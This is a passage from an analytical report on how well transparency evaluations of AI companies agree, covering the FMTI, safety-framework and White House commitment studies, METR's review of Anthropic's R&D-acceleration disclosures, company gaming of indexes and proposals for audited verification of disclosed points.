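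A bigger problem is that the results do not meet Campbell and Fiske's other requirement. The same calculation with the institute's Current Harms grades gives a correlation of 0.91. That domain covers safety test results, user privacy, watermarking, harmful incidents and military work, and has little to do with how much a company discloses. A measure of transparency should match the Information Sharing grades more closely than the Current Harms grades.

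With eight companies, the gap between 0.75 and 0.91 could easily be chance. Still, these results provide no evidence that the FMTI and the institute agree about transparency in particular. Both may be measuring something more general, such as how many people a company employs to work on safety and policy. The reviewers' overall impression of a company could also influence all of its grades.

### Safety frameworks and White House promises

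Two other studies use detailed lists of criteria, as the FMTI does, but apply them to narrower subjects.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, rated each document from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave lower marks to vague wording such as "we may consider" than to firm commitments. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

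*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scores 16 companies on promises they made in 2023 and 2024. These included testing their models for dangers, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their limits. The researchers turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in each company's own publications. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple scored 13%, and the average was about 53%.

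| Evaluation | What receives the score | Evidence | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMTI 2025 | A company, through one flagship model | Public information, including reports written for the index | No single date; companies could add information in August and September 2025 |
| AI Safety Index | A company | Public documents, safety tests, news and a survey | June 3, 2026 |
| Safety framework study | One document from each company | That document only | No exact date; before February 2026 |
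| White House study | A company, through its flagship where relevant | The company's own public documents | December 31, 2024 |

The White House study is closer to a transparency index than its title suggests. A company that kept a promise but published no evidence of it would score zero on that promise, so the results show how well outsiders can verify the promises. Some points are also weak evidence of conduct. Fourteen companies got full marks on watermarking, which helps people identify AI-generated images and audio, but several of them don't make models that produce either.

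Stelling and colleagues instead score safety frameworks on what each document commits a company to do, and they warn that the company may do more or less in practice. A short, honest framework that promised almost nothing would therefore get a low score.

Here are the results for companies that also have 2025 FMTI scores:

| Company | FMTI 2025 | White House study | Safety framework study |
|---|---|---|---|
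| IBM | 95 | 53% | – |
| Anthropic | 46 | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 41 | 77% | 20% |
| Amazon | 39 | 67% | 18% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 83% | 33% |
| Meta | 31 | 67% | 21% |
| xAI | 14 | – | 16% |

The FMTI's rank correlation is 0.54 with the safety framework study and −0.26 with the White House study, each based on six shared companies. Neither figure is precise enough to prove much, but the negative correlation is surprising because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the FMTI and the White House study, and Wang and colleagues modeled the White House study's method on the 2023 FMTI.

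IBM causes most of the disagreement. It leads the FMTI by a wide margin but ranks last of these six on its White House promises. The difference in dates doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the White House scores also correlate negatively (−0.38) with the same companies' FMTI scores from May 2024.

Security is a good example. The White House study gave IBM none of the three points for protecting its model's weights. In 2025, IBM earned the FMTI's point for describing how it prevents model theft. IBM may have published something new in between, and it wrote its own FMTI report, whereas Wang and colleagues relied on a search. The White House study also set a more specific test, with separate points for cybersecurity, protection against insiders and limits on staff access. (IBM lets anyone download its flagship's weights, so theft is a smaller concern for IBM than for OpenAI.)

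Evaluators can also disagree while using much of the same material. The institute based its Safety Frameworks domain on SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, but left the grading to its own reviewers. The reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead, partly because Google's framework uses more discretionary wording. The institute also saw a newer framework from Meta. Because the two evaluations share material, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

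### Three sources of disagreement

Investors also get differing ratings of how companies treat the environment, their workers and society. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compared the ratings of six agencies and found correlations between pairs of agencies ranging from 0.38 to 0.71.

The three economists sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories, so that they could divide the disagreement into three parts:

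- **Scope:** one agency covers a subject, such as lobbying, that another leaves out.
- **Measurement:** both cover a subject but judge the company differently on it.
- **Weight:** both reach the same judgment but count it differently in the total.

For a subject that both cover, let *a* and *b* be the two agencies' marks for a company, and *w* and *v* the weights they use. The difference in what the subject adds to the two totals is

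*wa* − *vb* = *w*(*a* − *b*) + (*w* − *v*)*b*.

The first part comes from measurement and the second from weight. Differences over subjects that only one agency covers come from scope. Across the six agencies, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that an agency's overall view of a company seemed to affect its marks on particular subjects. The same concern applies to the institute's reviewers.

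DeepSeek placed fourth on the FMTI but joint last in the institute's ranking. Much of this gap comes from differences in what the two evaluations cover. Seven of DeepSeek's 32 FMTI points were for computing power and basic model information, which none of the institute's ten Information Sharing indicators covers.

Five of the institute's ten indicators concern voluntary cooperation, and DeepSeek did none of the things they cover. It did not answer the survey, sign the Seoul commitments, take a public position on the EU's Code or endorse the superintelligence statement. It also did not report to the G7 scheme, though the institute notes that DeepSeek is not based in a G7 country. Some of these omissions may be due more to DeepSeek being a Chinese company than to secrecy.

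Measurement seems to matter less, at least for incident reporting, which both evaluations cover. DeepSeek got no FMTI points for disclosing security incidents or misuse. The institute's evidence lists only the reports that Chinese law requires companies to make to the authorities, and none published by DeepSeek.

The two evaluations weight incident reporting differently, however. It is worth two of the FMTI's 100 points, but it is one of only ten Information Sharing indicators. A reviewer who counted all ten equally would give it a tenth of the grade, five times its share of the FMTI. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon calculated how much each source contributed to the differences between sustainability ratings, but nobody can do the same for DeepSeek's gap without the reviewers' weights.

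Scope could also explain much of the disagreement about xAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI publishes many of its system prompts and has signed the Seoul commitments and the safety chapter of the EU's Code, and its founder, Elon Musk, often warns about extreme risks. These facts are relevant to at least four of the institute's ten indicators but only a few of the FMTI's 100.

A stricter test of convergent validity would compare only the subjects that both evaluations cover. Researchers could start with system prompts, since the institute found that only Anthropic and xAI publish theirs, and the FMTI has an indicator for the same disclosure. They could compare the results for each company, check the date of each document, and read the original wherever the results differ. Unlike a correlation between total scores, this would show which evaluator had made a mistake.

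## Does a higher score mean that the public knows more?

Two evaluations can agree about a company and both be wrong, because both usually rely on what the company says about itself. When the company Writer reported that Palmyra X5 cost $7–8 million to build, the FMTI's scorers could see that it had answered the question, but they had no invoices to check the answer against.

### What a point can mean

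A point on a transparency index might reflect any of four things: a company has made a statement, the statement is specific, it is true, and somebody can use it. Writer's figure could have some of these properties without the others:

| Property | Writer's cost figure | Does the FMTI check this? |
|---|---|---|
| A statement exists | Writer published a figure | Yes |
| It is specific | The figure is a narrow range, with computing listed separately | Yes, against written scoring notes |
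| It is true | Only invoices and payroll records could confirm it | No |
| Someone can use it | Investors can compare it with IBM's $10 million, though the two cover different costs | Only indirectly, through the choice of questions |

Wan and colleagues describe no stage at which the FMTI team checks answers against a company's internal records.

Outsiders can largely verify some disclosures themselves. If a company says it has released its model's weights, anyone can try to download them. But most of the 100 indicators concern things outsiders can't see, such as wages, training data and electricity use.

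Outsiders can still test whether a company's figures are consistent. Meta reported that training Llama 4 took 7.38 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which draw up to 700 watts each. At full power, that comes to about 5.2 million kilowatt-hours. Dividing Meta's estimate of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide by this gives 0.39 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the average for American electricity, so the two figures are consistent. However, Meta presumably calculated the emissions from the same chip-hours, so outsiders could catch an arithmetic error this way but not a wrong number of hours.

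### Writing for the checklist

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. EleutherAI applied it to the FMTI in 2023, calling the index "pay-to-win".

The FMTI weights its points equally, but some require far more work or carry far more risk for a company than others. Describing a feedback form takes an afternoon, while naming the sources of training data could help somebody sue. A company that wants a higher score will therefore start with the easy, low-risk points. Information is often risky to disclose because competitors, regulators or claimants could act on it, so these points also tend to be the least valuable to the public. A company's score could rise a long way before anyone learned anything it would have preferred to hide.

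Large companies can also pay staff to write a document for every item on the list, which small developers and research groups can't afford. EleutherAI pointed out that in 2023 a company could have reached 82 points by copying what at least one other developer already did. A company could then use a high score to deflect harder questions, a tactic critics call transparency-washing. The FMTI's own paper had listed gaming and transparency-washing as risks, and EleutherAI thought the index's founders had done nothing to avoid either.

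The 2025 results fit part of this. Companies earned about half of the downstream points but only about a quarter of the upstream ones. This doesn't prove that anyone was gaming the index, since many of the downstream points concern policies that companies would publish anyway.

The claim about staff does worse. Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI all wrote their own reports and could have hired as many writers as they liked, yet they scored between 31 and 41. Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller and scored 72 and 66. Wan and colleagues do conclude that scores depend considerably on the effort companies put in, and IBM's 95 suggests that money helps a company that is willing to answer. But money without willingness did not buy a high score. (The index leaves out universities and non-profits, so it can't show how the independent researchers EleutherAI was most worried about would have fared.)

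### Signs of a real gain

Some of the disclosures in the 2025 reports seem substantive. IBM and Writer published what their models cost, and IBM split its figure into four parts. Eight of the 13 companies described how they prevent the theft of model weights. Most of the companies in the White House commitments study had published nothing on that subject by the end of 2024.

The cost figures are more convincing than the security descriptions because they rule things out. A reader who trusts IBM's figure can conclude that Granite 3 8B did not cost $100 million. A description of security measures may rule out very little, since almost any company could write that it encrypts its files and limits access to them. To judge the eight descriptions, a security expert would have to note which ones commit the company to something specific.

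Another good sign is a disclosure that makes the company look bad. Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risks from its models. The commentator Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been skeptical of these reports but changed his mind because the August 2026 report revealed "rather alarming" information that the company did not have to disclose. A company writing only for praise would have left it out. His praise is conditional, however, on Anthropic not silently omitting the worst.

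Evaluators could test for gaming directly by keeping some questions secret. Education researchers use a similar method to find out whether teachers are coaching pupils for a particular exam. In 1998, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared results on Kentucky's state tests, which carried rewards and penalties for schools, with results on a national test that did not. In mathematics, scores on the state tests had risen roughly four times as much as scores on the national test.

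For a transparency index, the team would write 120 questions, publish 100, and score the other 20 only from documents that companies had already made public. Let *L* be a company's percentage on the listed questions and *H* its percentage on the hidden ones. The figure to watch is

(*L*₂ − *L*₁) − (*H*₂ − *H*₁),

where 1 and 2 are successive years. Suppose a company goes from 40% to 58% on the listed questions and from 30% to 35% on the hidden ones. The difference is 13 percentage points, so the company has opened up mostly where it expected credit. That could still be a real gain if the listed disclosures are useful. It would be a poor basis for calling the company more transparent in general. With only 20 hidden questions, one answer moves *H* by five points, so the team should average the result over all the companies.

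### Five companies in the middle

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that works on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Five of its members have 2025 FMTI scores: Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35) and Meta (31). They ranked fourth to ninth, with DeepSeek in eighth place. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

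If that is right, it limits what the index can achieve, because companies would disclose only enough to avoid embarrassment, even if the public needed to know more.

The cluster is unlikely to be pure chance. Five companies picked at random from the 13 would all rank outside the top three and bottom three only 1.6% of the time (21 of 1,287 combinations). But people who search a table of results for patterns will usually find some, so the cluster is less surprising than this figure makes it seem.

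The 2024 scores fit poorly with the team's explanation. Among the nine companies scored in both years, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had the four lowest scores in 2024, so if they were trying to avoid low ranks, they had failed. All four then lost points in 2025, as did Meta. Of those nine companies, only Mistral finished below the Forum's five members in 2025. The five ended up in the middle largely because the team added four new companies, three of which scored lower than all five.

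There are other possible reasons for similar scores:

- **They have the same things to hide and the same things to publish.** Anthropic earned three of the 34 upstream points and 43 of the other 66. A company with valuable technical secrets and millions of users could land in the middle of the table without giving its rank a thought.
- **They cooperated more than the companies below them.** Four of the five wrote their own reports, and Anthropic replied to its draft. None of the bottom three wrote a report.
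- **They copy each other.** Wan and colleagues found that Amazon's disclosures closely resemble Google's, and Anthropic's resemble OpenAI's. What looks like one group of five might be two pairs and Meta.

The FMTI team could compare these explanations using the draft scores it sent to companies. If companies mainly want to avoid a low rank, those with the lowest draft scores should have added the most information afterwards. If trade secrets explain the scores, companies should have added information about policies and products but almost none about data and computing, regardless of rank. The team could also ask the employees who approved the disclosures, although they might not admit to watching the rankings.

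### A sentence that was accurate but misleading

METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI models, recently tested whether Anthropic's public statements about how much AI is speeding up its research match its private evidence. The FMTI has no indicator for this speedup, but the case shows what a checklist would miss even with such an indicator.

Anthropic's public *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), by the consultant Brinsa, says the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading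 indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models the report covered posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found that the report had understated the acceleration. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The published sentence was arguably true, since 1.97 is less than two, and it was specific enough that a scorer with a checklist would have had no reason to withhold the point. But it hid how close the estimate was to the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy sets this threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, if AI is plausibly the cause. (Cotra works at METR but took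 no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.) METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, the end of the period the report covered. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based mainly on what it expected from future models.

An evaluator who checks a statement's accuracy should ask what a reasonable reader would conclude from it, as well as whether each word is correct.

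### What inside access adds

METR published a longer study on the same day as its review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined data on test scores, computing, headcount and the company's use of AI. That let them answer questions that nobody could settle from public documents:

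| Question | Scorers using public documents | METR, using internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company said how fast its research is going? | Can check | Can check |
| Does the public wording match the company's own estimate? | Can't check | Compared the public and private reports |
| Are unreleased models improving faster than released ones suggest? | Can't check | Examined test scores and the dates when staff began using the models |
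| Do the company's researchers agree about the cause? | Can't check | Found no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump in progress, with the pace otherwise unchanged, could explain the scores of the public models alone. Adding the scores of unreleased internal models makes that explanation much less plausible and raises the estimated pace of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

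Even with access, the METR team was uncertain how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Most of the team concluded that, on tasks that are easy to specify and grade, the models were improving about 2 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3. The benchmark estimate is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

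An outside reviewer can also improve the disclosure itself. When METR reviewed the February 2026 edition of the risk report, it objected to a staff survey because people answer such surveys unreliably. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it, which METR went on to find in the autumn. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the published February report after the review.

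### What readers still take on trust

Readers can't check most of this for themselves. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, and it used this right to publish a table of what it could and could not discuss.

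Anthropic's reason may well be sound, and Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason, and readers have no way to tell the two cases apart.

Anthropic also controlled part of the investigation. It could decline individual requests, and midway through the investigation it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their scores.

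METR itself has ties to AI companies. According to Bot Mutiny, it took no payment from Anthropic for the study but accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also admits that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, and it has a lot of access to lose. Its website lists earlier partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, the same five companies as in the Forum cluster.

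METR's willingness to publish an unwelcome finding is some evidence of independence. So is its openness about the terms, which varied between reviews of the same report:

| | October review, on misaligned AI | November assessment, on research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Internal risk report, company data and interviews |
| Anthropic's rights | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact information that was not public |
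| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, but that does not mean the review was more open. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it was fairly light and did not draw on the wider internal data METR used in November. The company therefore had less to redact. Because the number of redactions is a bad measure of how much a check is worth, evaluators should look at the evidence and the terms instead.

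### Audits that a company can't decline

METR's work depended on Anthropic's permission. Large frontier developers will have less choice under Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, which requires annual independent audits of them starting in 2028. It is the first US state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

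Requiring yearly audits has an advantage over waiting for companies to invite auditors, because companies with something to hide are the least likely to invite them. It could also make audits comparable from one year to the next. How much the public learns will depend on what auditors examine and what they publish. An auditor might confirm that a company followed its own safety procedures without checking its public claims about energy use or data workers. The requirement also covers only the largest developers of advanced models, so it probably won't help anyone verify Writer's costs.

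An audit can be useful even if the evidence behind it stays secret. Investors rely on financial auditors' opinions without seeing the company's ledgers because auditors follow common standards, need a license and can be sued for carelessness. Auditors of AI companies are subject to far less of this, so METR's readers have to rely heavily on its reputation. Evaluators can treat a legal audit as strong evidence if the auditor states which claims it checked, what access it had and who paid.

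### Checking the claims behind the points

Checking a random sample of an index's points is enough to estimate how reliable they are. The 13 companies earned 529 points in total in 2025. Suppose the FMTI team drew 60 of these at random and asked an independent auditor to confidentially compare the disclosure behind each one with the company's records. If all 60 disclosures were accurate, readers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the points rested on false statements. If six were false, the best estimate would be 10%, with a range of roughly 5% to 20%.

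The possibility of an audit would also discourage false claims. If an auditor checks a share *f* of all points and a company has made *k* false claims, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If 60 of the 529 points were checked, *f* would be 11%. A company with one false claim would have an 11% chance of having it discovered, and a company with ten would have about a 70% chance of having at least one discovered. The sample would be too small to compare companies because it would include, on average, fewer than five points for each.

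The auditor should report one of three results for each claim: confirmed, contradicted, or access refused. A company may refuse access because the records contain a customer's secrets, so a refusal doesn't prove that the claim is false. It would still be useful to know if one company refused every request.

The index could then label each point by the evidence behind it:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
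|---|---|---|
| Stated | Readers have only the company's word | Writer's cost in the 2025 edition |
| Publicly verified | Outsiders have confirmed it and anyone can repeat the check | A researcher downloads a model's weights |
| Privately verified | An auditor has confirmed it from records that readers can't see | An accountant compares Writer's cost with its invoices |

These labels should not count toward the total score. If verification earned extra points, companies that could afford auditors would rise in the ranking, and EleutherAI's pay-to-win objection would apply more strongly. For the same reason, the evaluator or a shared fund should pay for the random checks.

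Evaluators should also keep a dated copy of every disclosure and record the ones that companies later withdraw. The FMTI gives the same zero to a company that never disclosed something and one that stopped disclosing it, as AI21 Labs did with its energy figures. A separate "withdrawn" label would show which disclosures were lost. If a company leaves an old figure online but hasn't published one for its new model, evaluators should use a different label, such as "not updated".

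An index should treat corrections differently from withdrawals. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August report disclosed that a safeguard had for eleven months failed to cover some contractors' use of its models. An index that deducted a point for such an admission would give companies a reason to leave their mistakes uncorrected. It would be better for the index to keep the point, date the correction, and show readers both versions.
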